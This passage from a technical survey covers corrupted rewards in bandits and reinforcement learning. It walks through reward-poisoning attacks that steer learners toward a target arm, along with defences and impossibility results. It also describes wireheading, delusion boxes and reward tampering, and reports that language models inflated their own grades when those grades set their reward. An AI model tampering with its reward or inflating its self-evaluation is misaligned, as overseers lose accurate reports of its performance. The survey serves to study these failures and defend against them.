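Exp3's guarantee still holds for the swapped rewards. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound √(2TK ln K) is 167. The table shows how both can be true for a learner that pulls each arm half the time.

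| Rounds | Good arm's observed total | Learner's observed total | Observed shortfall | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 clean | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 5,000 swapped | 0 | 2,500 | −2,500 | 2,500 |
| All | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

On the clean rounds, the learner earns 2,500 less than the good arm. On the swapped rounds, the good arm shows 0 and each pull of the bad arm shows 1, so the learner appears to earn 2,500 more, which cancels the loss on the clean rounds. Clean-round regret, which ignores this apparent gain, is 2,500, and true regret is 5,000. Observed regret averages about 40 rather than 0 because it compares the learner with whichever arm has the higher observed total.

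Low observed regret doesn't show that a learner has chosen well here, because one that plays the bad arm in every round also has an expected observed regret of about 40, with a true regret of 10,000. Gupta and colleagues point out that no algorithm can keep clean-round regret to the order of √T at every level of corruption. Exp3 can keep observed regret to that order only because the altered rounds count in its favour.

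### Expert advice: C or its square root

The choice of measure also explains why two papers on a related problem report different rates. In prediction with expert advice, the learner chooses among N options, called experts, and after each round sees the losses of all of them. (A loss is a penalty between 0 and 1.) If the losses are random and the best expert leads by a gap Δ, the best achievable regret is of order log N / Δ, however long the game lasts. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, proved that with corruption the regret is of order

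log N / Δ + C.

A year later, Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, proved a bound of order

log N / Δ + √(C · log N / Δ).

Both results cover essentially the same algorithm, multiplicative weights with a learning rate that falls as 1/√t. Like Exp3, it weights each option exponentially by its record, but it doesn't need to estimate the losses of options it did not choose. Amir and colleagues measure regret using true mean losses, with corruption affecting only what the learner sees, while Ito uses the losses after corruption. For ten experts and a gap of 0.1, the two expressions give the following values, leaving out constants.

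| C | Amir and colleagues, true regret | Ito, observed regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 23 |
| 100 | 123 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 1,023 | 175 |
| 10,000 | 10,023 | 503 |

The square root cannot carry over to true regret. Amir and colleagues consider two experts, one whose true loss is always 0 and one whose true loss is always 1, and an adversary that makes both losses appear to be 0 for the first C rounds. The learner cannot tell which expert is better during those rounds, so if the better one was chosen at random, the learner's true regret over them is C/2 on average. Its observed regret is zero because every choice showed a loss of 0.

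Ito's bound implies the earlier one. The square root of C · log N / Δ is at most half the sum of C and log N / Δ, and switching from observed to true regret adds at most 2C, which gives a true regret of order log N / Δ + C. The reverse argument fails, so Ito's theorem is stronger. It still gives no better rate for true losses, and Ito acknowledges that a rate linear in C is the best possible there. The regret bound for Zimmert and Seldin's bandit algorithm likewise grows as √C when measured in observed rewards and as C when measured in true ones.

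Amir and colleagues also found that two versions of multiplicative weights, which are identical when the learning rate is fixed, can perform very differently under corruption. One version applies the current rate to each expert's whole past record. The other applies to each loss the rate in force when the loss arrived, so early losses permanently keep a larger weight. Suppose the gap Δ is 0.1 and an adversary makes the worse of two experts look better by 1 in each of the first 100 rounds. Under the first version, the false lead of 100 disappears after about 1,000 more rounds, which adds roughly 100 to the regret. Under the second, it takes more than 10,000 rounds to disappear and adds over 1,000. In general, the second version's regret can be of order C/Δ.

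### Steering a learner through its own guarantee

An attacker may want the learner to choose one particular option, such as the attacker's own product, rather than just do badly. The literature on this problem usually assumes that the attacker sees which arm the learner pulled and the reward it drew before altering that reward. It measures the attack by the total size of the changes to the rewards.

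*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) starts with an attacker who knows the true means. When the learner pulls the target arm, the attacker does nothing. When it pulls a better arm, the attacker lowers the reward by that arm's lead over the target plus a small margin. The target is then the best arm under the altered rewards. A learner whose regret is of order log T therefore pulls the other arms only about log T times, so the attack succeeds with little total change to the rewards.

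The earlier attack on UCB1, which set every reward from the arm with mean 0.9 to 0, works in the same way. It leaves the arm with mean 0.6 ahead by 0.6, so by the UCB1 theorem the attack changes rewards by a total of at most 234 over 100,000 rounds and at most 280 over a million. Between those two points, the learner's true loss grows tenfold, to nearly 300,000.

Raising the rewards of the target arm would also make it look best, but the attacker would have to alter rewards in almost every round. An attacker who doesn't know the means can use the running averages, lowering each reward from another arm just enough to keep that arm's average safely below the target's. Jun and colleagues prove that this works against UCB and ε-greedy with total changes to the rewards of order log T. ε-greedy plays the arm with the best average except in random trials, which become rarer over time.

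Later papers asked whether the attack could succeed with a smaller total change to the rewards, and their results differ because they allow different alterations. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the total change needed against UCB to the order of √(log T) and proved a nearly matching lower bound. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, proved that an attacker needs a total change of order log T to defeat UCB. Zuo lets altered rewards take any value, so one enormous negative reward can push an arm's average so low that UCB never pulls it again. Rangi and colleagues require rewards to stay between 0 and 1. They show that UCB then eventually pulls every arm at least log(T/2) times whatever rewards it receives, so the attacker has to keep altering them.

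Randomised learners designed for adversarial rewards are no safer. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, consider any learner whose regret is at most M·T^α for some α below 1. Exp3 has α = 1/2. Put in terms of rewards, their argument runs as follows:

1. The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards alone and changes the reward of any other arm to 0.
2. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. Its situation is therefore the same as in a game whose real rewards are the altered ones, and its regret bound holds for those rewards.
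3. If the target always pays at least ρ, each pull of another arm adds at least ρ to the observed regret.
4. The learner can therefore pull other arms at most M·T^α/ρ times, and the attack costs no more than that.

For Exp3 with two arms, a million rounds and ρ = 0.5, the earlier bound of 1,665 means that the learner pulls the non-target arm at most 3,330 times. Ma and Zhou note that an attacker can steer a learner with a better regret rate by changing the rewards less in total. The attacker does not need to know which algorithm the learner uses.

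If the target arm sometimes gives zero reward, the attacker must also raise its reward slightly in those rounds, by an amount that shrinks over time. The total change to the rewards is then of order T^((1+α)/2), or T^(3/4) against Exp3. Ma and Zhou prove that, in general, an attacker who doesn't know the learner's algorithm cannot succeed with a smaller order of change.

Step 2 applies with or without an attacker. A scoring rule that is wrong in the same way from the start produces the same observations, so a no-regret learner will follow it just as reliably, as it did with arms A and B.

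Steering a learner can also leave its true regret small. In one of Ma and Zhou's examples, the rewards of two arms differ by 1/√T in every round, so always playing the worse one gives a total regret of √T. A seller whose product is nearly as good as a rival's could therefore take almost all the recommendations while the learner still meets a √T bound on true regret. A defence that guarantees low true regret does not necessarily prevent this kind of attack.

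### Environments that are expensive to poison

In an ordinary bandit, the rewards of one arm carry no information about another, so an attacker can alter each arm separately. In a linear bandit, where mean rewards are weighted sums of features, all arms share the same unknown weights. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, showed that this link can prevent an attacker from steering the learner with only a small total change to the rewards.

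Their example has three arms with features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true weights are (1, 1), so the arms' rewards are 1, 3 and 1. The attacker wants the learner to play the first arm almost always. It can alter only a vanishing share of that arm's rewards, so the learner will discover that the arm's reward is 1, which means the second weight is 1. If the learner's estimate of the first weight is w, it expects 2 + w from the second arm and 2 − w from the third. Changing w to lower one of these estimates raises the other, so at least one is always 2 or more. That exceeds the first arm's reward, so LinUCB, the standard algorithm for the problem, will not settle on the first arm. Without the third arm, the attack is easy because the attacker can alter rewards as if w were −2, which makes the second arm's reward appear to be 0.

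Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, extended this result to linear Markov decision processes, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in the features of a state and action. The attacker has a target policy π†. The process counts as attackable if, against any no-regret learner, total changes that grow more slowly than the number of episodes T are enough to make the learner follow π† in all but a vanishing share of episodes. To decide whether this is possible, the attacker looks for altered reward weights that make ε as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

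- in every state that π† visits, the total reward expected after the target action exceeds that of any other action by at least ε;
- the rewards for the target actions keep their true values;
- the altered weights stay within a fixed size limit.

This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. The process is attackable if and only if the largest ε is positive. In an attackable process, the attacker needs to alter rewards only when the learner departs from π†, which a no-regret learner does rarely. If the process is not attackable, at least one standard no-regret algorithm, LSVI-UCB, resists every attack whose total change to the rewards grows more slowly than T. With one step per episode, the conditions reduce to those for linear bandits.

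In a process with several steps, an attack can also fail because of what happens after an action. Suppose the target action in a hallway leads to room 1 nine times in ten and to room 2 otherwise, while another action always leads to room 2. Under the target policy π†, room 1 gives a reward of 0, room 2 gives 1 and the hallway gives 0. Since π† visits both rooms regularly, changing their rewards would take more alterations than the attacker can make. The target action is then worth 0.1. If altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker cannot bring the other action's value below 1 by lowering its reward in the hallway, so the target action still looks worse.

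Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the criterion on three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a car that has to climb a hill and a pendulum. They first trained a model to represent each task in linear form. When the criterion predicted that an attack would succeed, the learner adopted the attacker's policy in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. When it predicted failure, the learner did not adopt that policy in 88 to 93 per cent of cases. The prediction applies to the learned linear representation, and different training runs on the same task could give different predictions, so a prediction of failure does not guarantee that the underlying task is safe.

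### Defences and what they assume

BARBAR's random draws don't protect against an attacker who sees each draw before altering the reward. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) worked out how much reward a learner can lose to such an attacker. Suppose one of K arms gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the attacker turns the first C rewards of 1 into 0. The learner can't rule out an arm until it has pulled it more than C times. With ten arms and C = 100, any learner will lose at least 400 in reward over the first 500 rounds for some position of the good arm. In general the loss is of order KC, compared with C when the adversary must act before the draw.

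If C is known, a learner can achieve this rate by widening the confidence intervals of arm elimination to allow for it. It then eliminates a bad arm with gap Δ after about log T / Δ² + C/Δ pulls. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the attack adds about C per arm.

A learner that doesn't know C faces a harder trade-off. If its regret without an attack is R, some attack of order R makes its regret linear in T. If R is of order √T, an attack of order √T is enough, so a bound of the form √T + C^β must be at least of order T when C is √T. This requires β to be at least 2. The algorithm of Wang, Zuo and colleagues achieves √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors. Even smaller attacks are enough against a learner with regret of order log T, and no bound that combines a power of log T with a power of C is possible. A learner protected against unknown attacks therefore can't keep logarithmic regret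 when nobody attacks.

The same pattern appears in linear bandits with fixed weights. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) eliminate arms in phases. The added loss is linear in C if the learner knows C and quadratic if it does not. Di and Gu also allow the weights to change adversarially, but they need to know C. Their regret counts only the clean rewards, so they cannot treat the attacker's changes as one more source of adversarial reward. Their algorithm limits how far one observation can move an estimate, using a quantity chosen for each action instead of the inverse of the action's probability. For an infinite set of actions, the method uses a fine grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of features, and no efficient algorithm with the same rate is known.

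Rangi and colleagues drop the limit on how much the attacker can alter rewards, but let the learner pay in any round to see the true reward, through a secure channel or an audit. The learner can explore using only checked rewards and then commit to the best arm, ignoring whatever it observes afterwards. When the gaps between the arms' mean rewards are fixed, this takes on the order of log T checks and restores regret of order log T, however much the attacker alters. They also prove that no learner can achieve this regret with a number of checks of lower order than log T.

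| Defence | Adversary | What the learner needs | True regret, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues, wide intervals | sees the arm first | C | Σ 1/Δ + KC |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues, phases | sees the arm first | no knowledge of C | √(KT) + KC² |
| Di and Gu, K actions with d features | sees the arm first; weights may change | C | √(dT) + dC |
| Rangi and colleagues, unlimited checks | sees the arm first; no limit on changes | about log T checks | log T |
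| Rangi and colleagues, at most B checks | acts before the draw; budget C | B checks | the smaller of C and T/√B |

A fixed cap on checks weakens the result, because B checks cannot reliably detect a gap much smaller than 1/√B, and missing such a gap in all T rounds adds about T/√B to the regret. With a million rounds and 10,000 checks, the added regret is about 10,000, so the checks improve on the order-C bound only when the corruption C is larger than that. Rangi and colleagues leave open whether a limited number of checks can give a similar guarantee against an attacker who sees the arm first.

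## The corrupt reward Markov decision process and its impossibility results

A limit on total corruption does not suit faults that recur whenever the agent returns to the same situation. To study such faults, Everitt and colleagues extended the Markov decision process with a function that describes how the reward goes wrong in each state.

### The model

A corrupt reward MDP is a tuple

(S, A, R, P, r*, c).

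S, A and P are the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP. R is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, and r*(s) is the true reward for being in state s. The corruption function c takes a state and a true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes there:

r̂(s) = c(s, r*(s)).

This c is a function, unlike the corruption level C, which is a total. Rewards depend only on the state, but this is not a real restriction because the state can include the last action. The agent always knows which state it is in, but it sees only r̂, never r*.

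For a single environment, a list of true and observed rewards would do just as well as c. The corruption function becomes useful when the agent does not know which environment it faces. The designer then describes a class of environments by saying which transition, reward and corruption functions are possible, and the agent has to cope with all of them. Let G(μ, π) be the expected total true reward of policy π over t steps in environment μ. The regret of π in μ is

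max over π′ of G(μ, π′) − G(μ, π),

and its worst-case regret is the largest value of this over the class. The policy π may depend on everything the agent has observed so far, so it stands for a whole learning procedure. The comparison is with a policy that knows μ from the start.

### Sensor faults, bad scoring rules and seized reward channels

The model covers very different faults. If a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum, then c(shower, x) = 1 whatever the true reward x, while c(kitchen, x) = x in the kitchen, where the sensor works. In the boat race, c raises the observed reward on the loop in the lagoon. If an agent takes control of its reward channel and sets its reward to the maximum, c returns 1 in every state where the agent controls the channel.

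Earlier work had concentrated on seized channels, a problem known as wireheading or self-delusion. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined an agent with access to a "delusion box", which it can program to alter its observations in any way before they reach it. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to such a box existing, and expects an average reward of r̄ if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least p, because the box can show a reward of 1 at every step. Not using it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p). A reward-maximising agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds if r̄ is 0.5. Ring and Orseau argue that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their observations would use it too. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using it, since it learns nothing about the outside world from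 a box it has programmed itself.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) studies the same incentive in a model where reward depends on observations and not directly on states. It derives conditions under which manipulating the measurement yields more reward than doing the task, and reports that language models inflated their own grades when those grades determined their reward.

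Representing all these faults with one function lets us prove theorems about them together, but it hides differences that matter for repairing them. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALab* that "corruption" here covers both inaccurate rewards, which misdescribe the task, and insecure rewards, which the agent can tamper with. Blocking the agent's access to the scoring program protects against tampering, but it would not have helped in the boat race, where the agent never touched the program.

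Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input, and propose a different remedy for each. An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function gains nothing by replacing that function with one that gives higher rewards, but it may still gain by covering the camera that provides the function's input. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, likewise list misspecified rewards, wireheading and delusion boxes as separate problems with separate solutions.

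The model also assumes that c never changes, so the same state always gives the same observed reward. Kumar and colleagues built a simulated world that is awkward to describe this way. Its reward is the distance between two blocks that the agent can pick up. Moving one block falsifies the reward until the program next sets it, while moving the other falsifies it permanently. An agent trained to maximise this reward went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples it was supposed to collect. With a fixed c, the model can describe permanent damage only if the state records whether the damage has happened. Everitt and colleagues left open the question of how to handle corruption that the agent's own actions can change.

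### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose that the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, with rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half the highest worst-case regret of any policy. The proof pairs each environment μ with a mirror image μ⁻ in which good and bad states are swapped.

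1. A state with true reward x in μ has true reward 1 − x in μ⁻.
2. The corruption function of μ⁻ first undoes this reversal and then applies c, so c⁻(s, x) = c(s, 1 − x). The observed reward in state s is c(s, 1 − (1 − r*(s))) = c(s, r*(s)), the same as in μ.
3. The agent sees the same states and rewards in both environments, so it behaves in the same way in both.
4. At every step its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1. If it earns G in μ over t steps, it earns t − G in μ⁻.
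5. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in μ. The worst policy for μ is the best one for μ⁻, where it earns t − m.
6. The agent's regret is M − G in μ and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in μ⁻. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.
7. M − m is the largest regret possible in μ. Applying the argument to the environment where M − m is greatest gives the theorem.

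Avoiding the shower is no safer for the robot than standing in it, because the reward for baking cakes instead may be false and the reward for showering genuine.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, turned the mirror image into a game with two buttons, one of which pays a point. A reporter announces each result, accurately for the first four rounds. If the announcements then reverse, either the payouts have swapped or the reporter has begun to lie, and further play cannot show which. A verified record of one later round settles the question, because in this game a reporter who starts lying lies in every round from then on. Nik Khah gave such records to several language models and asked for a one-letter verdict without written reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B identified every lying reporter, but it also called an honest reporter a liar 38 per cent of the time when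 nothing had changed. A learner can thus receive evidence that settles the question and still draw the wrong conclusion. In the setting of the theorem, one verified record would settle much less, because c can corrupt the reward differently in each state.

Without some assumption about the corruption, no learner can improve its worst case by using the reward, because the corruption function c may return the same number in every state. For any learner, there is a policy that ignores rewards and has a worst-case regret at least as low. Everitt and colleagues conclude that "no agent can outperform a random agent", but the theorem does not quite imply this, because some ways of ignoring the reward are better than others. Suppose a robot has ten buttons, one leading to room 1 and nine leading to room 2. If it presses buttons at random, it spends nine tenths of its time in room 2, so its average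 regret is 0.9 if room 1 is worth 1 and room 2 is worth nothing. If it chooses between the rooms by tossing a fair coin, its average regret is never more than 0.5, which is the theorem's lower bound.

### Assumptions that restrict the corruption

A class with every corruption function leaves no connection between observed and true reward, so the theorem is not surprising, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. They went on to ask what happens under much more favourable conditions:

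- The designers know of some safe states, such as the laboratory, where the observed reward is correct.
- At most q of the other states, called risky, are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- Good states are common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. At least half of them are therefore worth 1/2 or more.

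A small q rules out most mirror images, since reversing the true reward changes it in almost every state. Assuming easy movement and many good states makes the agent's task easier, which makes a negative result stronger. Without the assumption about good states, the only valuable state might be a corrupt one whose observed reward is 0, the same as that of hundreds of worthless states. Everitt and colleagues did not assume that the safe states are good, because an agent could then do well by never leaving them. They also decided against assuming that the error is small in every state, since the shower, the lagoon and the seized channel all involve large errors.

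*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) cites the no-free-lunch theorem and then limits the form of the corruption instead of its extent. Every state may be corrupt, by any amount, but the error in a given state must be the same whichever action the agent asks about. A button that adds 100 to every score meets this condition, while a fault that overwrites every score with the same number violates it and leaves no information about which action is better. The restriction helps only if the agent can get feedback on actions other than the one it takes.

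### Two agents in five rooms

Everitt and colleagues compare two agents that assign a probability to each environment in the class and update it as they observe states and rewards. The reward maximiser chooses the policy with the highest expected observed reward. The other agent, called the cautious agent here, allows for corrupt rewards and chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward. It uses the observed reward only as evidence, so one might expect it to avoid the shower.

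The theorem is that, with n risky states and q ≥ 2, some class of environments meets all the conditions and gives both agents a worst-case average regret that tends to 1 − 1/n. With 100 risky states, this limit is 0.99, out of a maximum of 1.

An example with five rooms shows why. Each room has its own button that leads to it, the possible rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and at most two rooms are corrupt.

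| Room | Observed reward | True reward if no room is corrupt | True reward if A and E are corrupt | Average true reward over all 81 possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.95 |

After trying every room, the reward maximiser settles in E. If A and E are corrupt, it earns a true reward of 0.2 per step when it could earn 1 in A, so its average regret is 0.8, or 1 − 1/5. This case meets the condition on good states because the five true rewards are the same numbers as before in a different order.

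The cautious agent knows that up to two of the readings may be wrong, which leaves 81 possible true reward functions that satisfy the condition on good states. If the agent considers these equally likely, E has the highest expected true reward, since its true reward is below its reading in only ten of them. The cautious agent therefore settles in E as well. Staying longer gives it no new information, because E shows a reward of 1 every time.

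An agent with different beliefs might choose another room, but the same construction works for whichever room it prefers. Some environment produces the same readings even though the preferred room is worth only 1/n and the room with the lowest reading is worth 1. If the preferred room has the lowest reading, no corruption is needed because the readings can be true.

### What the argument depends on

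The construction changes two rooms, so it needs q to be at least 2. If only one of the five rooms could be corrupt, the reading in E would have to be correct. If E were the corrupt room, the other four readings would be correct, and since none of them is 1, no room would be worth 1. This would violate the condition on good states, which requires at least one such room.

The result also depends on the agent learning about a room's reward only by standing in it. If it could learn about E from another room, it could discover the fault. Finally, both agents commit to a single favourite room. The theorem does not cover an agent that chooses at random among several promising rooms, and quantilisation takes advantage of this.

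The theorem assumes little about the agent's prior, meaning its beliefs before it observes anything. For the cautious agent, the proof requires only that in some environment the agent's beliefs rank one state above all others once it has visited every state. Nearly all priors meet this condition, although some highly uniform ones may not.

However, the prior greatly affects how much the cautious agent can expect to lose. By definition, its policy minimizes expected regret under its own beliefs. In the example, each of the 81 possibilities includes a room worth 1, so the cautious agent expects to lose 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 per step in E. The loss of 0.8 occurs in only one of the 81.

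When the cautious agent has good information about likely faults, it can also behave quite differently from the reward maximiser. Suppose one sensor in 1,000 sticks at 1 and the rest are accurate, one room in 10,000 is truly worth 1, and the average room is worth 0.5. A reading of 1 is then false about 91 per cent of the time, and a room that shows it is worth about 0.55 on average. The cautious agent will therefore prefer a room that shows 0.9, while the reward maximiser will go to the room that shows 1.

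Kumar and colleagues point out that, in Bayesian methods generally, an agent cannot learn from its data how probable each observation is given the true reward, because the true reward never appears in the data. Someone has to supply these probabilities in advance, and the agent may exploit any mistake in them.

Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a related result for an agent that tries to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. Any behaviour that follows from a reward function and a way of planning also follows from the opposite reward function and the opposite way of planning. The two explanations are about equally simple, so simplicity is no basis for choosing between them. One of the simplest explanations is that the person wants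 to do exactly what they do, which makes every mistake intentional. For a corrupt reward, the corresponding explanation is that the observed reward is the true one. This is the shortest explanation of any set of readings, but it is wrong in the lagoon example.

### Whether the worst case is the right measure

Worst-case regret does not depend on how likely each environment is. A designer who has tested the sensors may reasonably think that μ is 99 times as likely as its mirror image. The best policy for μ then has an expected regret of 1 per cent of M − m across the pair, although its worst-case regret is M − m. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore does not show that observed rewards are useless to someone with good reason to trust most of them.

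The worst case is a better guide to what happens when an agent searches for high rewards. Even if faults are rare, the search tends to lead the agent to an overrated state, just as a policy that maximises a reward model's score picks the kind of answer the model scores too highly. Everitt and colleagues similarly observe that the corrupt states in their boat race and shower examples are the very ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption were unrelated to preference. Worst-case regret is a reasonable measure for a reward maximiser whose errors include large overestimates, but it is much too pessimistic for a cautious agent with roughly correct beliefs about faults.

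### Limits on corrupt states and limits on total corruption

The number of corrupt states, q, and the corruption level, C, measure different things. Suppose bots falsify the clicks on every headline for 100 rounds and then stop. C is at most 100, but every arm is corrupt during those rounds. A fixed corruption function cannot describe this attack unless the state includes the time.

In the five rooms, by contrast, only A and E are corrupt, but their readings are wrong by 0.8 in every round, so C is 8,000 after 10,000 rounds. A regret bound of order C then guarantees nothing, as with any persistent error. A limit on C ensures that clean observations eventually outnumber corrupted ones, but a limit on q alone still allows every visit to E to give the same false reading.

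*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies a case between these two. At each step, a biased coin toss determines whether the learner receives a draw from the true reward distribution or a corrupted reward. Total corruption can grow in proportion to time, as it does in E, where the learner never receives an uncorrupted reward. But here, if most tosses produce true draws, the learner receives mostly uncorrupted rewards from every state and action it visits, and it can limit the influence of the rest by giving less weight to extreme values.

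A limit on q has a weakness, because the number of corrupt states depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If the state records where in the shower the robot is standing, one wet sensor corrupts many states. The fraction of corrupt states is less sensitive to such choices and may stay small for a local fault, but it does not stay small when the robot can take over the reward channel. If a robot has 100 possible positions and the state also records whether it has taken over the channel, there are 200 states, and in half of them the designer no longer controls the channel.

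## Learning about reward from other sources, and choosing at random among good options

In the five-room example, the agent could learn about room E only by standing in it. Everitt and colleagues call such a state self-observing. A false high reading does particular harm there, because it draws the agent to the one room whose reward it cannot check against another reading. They propose that the agent get readings about a state from somewhere else or, if there are none, choose at random among the states that look good.

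### Decoupled feedback

Feedback is decoupled if an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another state. In the formal model, an agent in state s sees a pair (s′, r̂ₛ(s′)), where s′ is a randomly drawn state and r̂ₛ(s′) is the reward reading for s′ available in s. The reading is blank if no information about s′ is available in s. An ordinary corrupt reward MDP is the special case in which every reading is blank except the one for the current state.

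A state is now corrupt if any reading the agent receives there is wrong, whichever state the reading describes. A short circuit in the shower may falsify everything a robot learns there, but when the robot is in the kitchen, a person can still tell it what showering is worth.

Suppose there are two states, rewards are 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. The table compares an agent that gets readings about both states, whichever state it is in, with an agent that sees only its current state's reward.

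| Feedback | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | (0, 1) |
| Current state only | 0 and blank | blank and 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent can rule out every answer except (0, 1), because any other would mean that both states are corrupt. The other agent can rule out only (1, 0), so both states may still be worth 0, if state 2 is corrupt, or 1, if state 1 is corrupt.

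Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if it can get from any state to any other and each state s′ meets one of two conditions:

- the agent can observe the reward of s′ from a state known to be safe;
- the agent can observe it from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states.

In the first case, the reading is correct by assumption. In the second, at most q readings are wrong, so more than q are correct. The correct readings all agree, so a majority vote gives the true reward. With exactly 2q observers, the vote could be tied. The two-state example has only 2q observers, and the agent succeeds because their readings happen to match.

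In the five rooms q is 2, so the agent needs readings about each room from all five. If A and E are corrupt, the readings from B, C and D still give 1 for A and 0.2 for E, so these values have a majority of at least three to two.

To take these votes, the agent needs a reading for every pair of observing and observed states. In the proof, the agent moves at random, and the expected time to collect the readings is at most 4D·|A|^(2D)·|S|³, where D is the diameter. For the five rooms the bound is 12,500 steps, although about 95 are enough on average. With four actions and a diameter of 10, the factor |A|^(2D) alone exceeds a trillion, so the theorem shows that the agent can learn but doesn't guarantee that it will learn quickly.

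Once the agent knows r*, it faces an ordinary MDP. It can switch to UCRL2, whose regret grows roughly as √t, so its average regret tends to zero. The average regret of the cautious agent in the five-room example also tends to zero, because by definition no policy has lower expected regret. If its regret in some environment grew in proportion to time, its expected regret would eventually exceed that of exploring and then running UCRL2. The guarantee is weaker in environments that the agent considers unlikely. If it gives the actual environment a probability of one in 1,000, the upper bound on its regret there is 1,000 times as high.

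A majority vote protects against faults that depend on where the agent is, such as sensor faults. It does not help if a supervisor wrongly believes that showering is valuable, because the supervisor will make the same mistake wherever the agent is. And if every state may be corrupt, all the readings could be wrong in a consistent way, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies again.

### Which learning methods meet the condition

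Ordinary reinforcement learning does not meet this condition. The agent observes each state's reward only from that state, so it can learn the true reward only if no state is corrupt or the designers know that all of them are safe.

Occasional careful evaluation does much better. If a person reviews situations with the robot back in a safe laboratory, the first condition holds for every situation they discuss. An agent could also learn values from stories, such as news reports and novels. It can hear about almost any situation from almost anywhere, so the number of observers may well exceed 2q.

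Learning from a person's actions is a borderline case. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers the true reward by watching what someone who knows it does. An action mainly reveals how the person compares the states they can reach from the current one, so each state may have few observers. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which a robot can go to either of two rooms, or wait and let the person's action affect where they end up. Whenever the robot waits in room 2, it sees the person choose to stay, yet half the time they end up in room 1. The person may want to stay and succeed only half the time, or the robot may be misreading actions in room 2 while the person tries to leave and succeeds half the time. The person's actions make no difference in room 1, so watching them there doesn't show which explanation is right. A robot that thinks faults are rare will choose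 the first explanation and stay in room 2 forever, which is the worst possible policy if the second is true.

This example is more contrived than the shower example, so such agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary reward maximisers. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining sources, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

### Quantilisation

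An agent that has only its own reward readings can still avoid committing to the highest one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisers as a safer alternative to agents that maximise expected utility. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

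A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution over options, ranks the options by observed reward and draws at random from the top fraction. If that fraction is a tenth, no option becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. A disaster that originally had a one-in-a-million chance then has at most a one-in-100,000 chance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also asks where trusted distributions come from, which the method leaves to the designer.

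The version for corrupt reward MDPs treats all states alike. The agent

1. walks at random until it has visited every state;
2. lists the states whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ;
3. picks one of them, each with equal probability, and stays there.

To bound its regret, Everitt and colleagues reuse the favourable conditions from their negative result, including the one that at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. Suppose also that no state is known to be safe. The list then has at least (1 − δ)|S| entries, of which at most q are corrupt. (Corruption can also hide good states from the list, but each hidden state uses up one of the q, and the bound still holds.) With probability at least 1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|), the agent picks a state with a correct reading and earns at least δ per step. Its average regret is therefore at most

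1 − δ · [1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)].

A higher threshold makes the correct entries better but shortens the list, which makes a corrupt pick more likely. The best balance is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and the bound becomes

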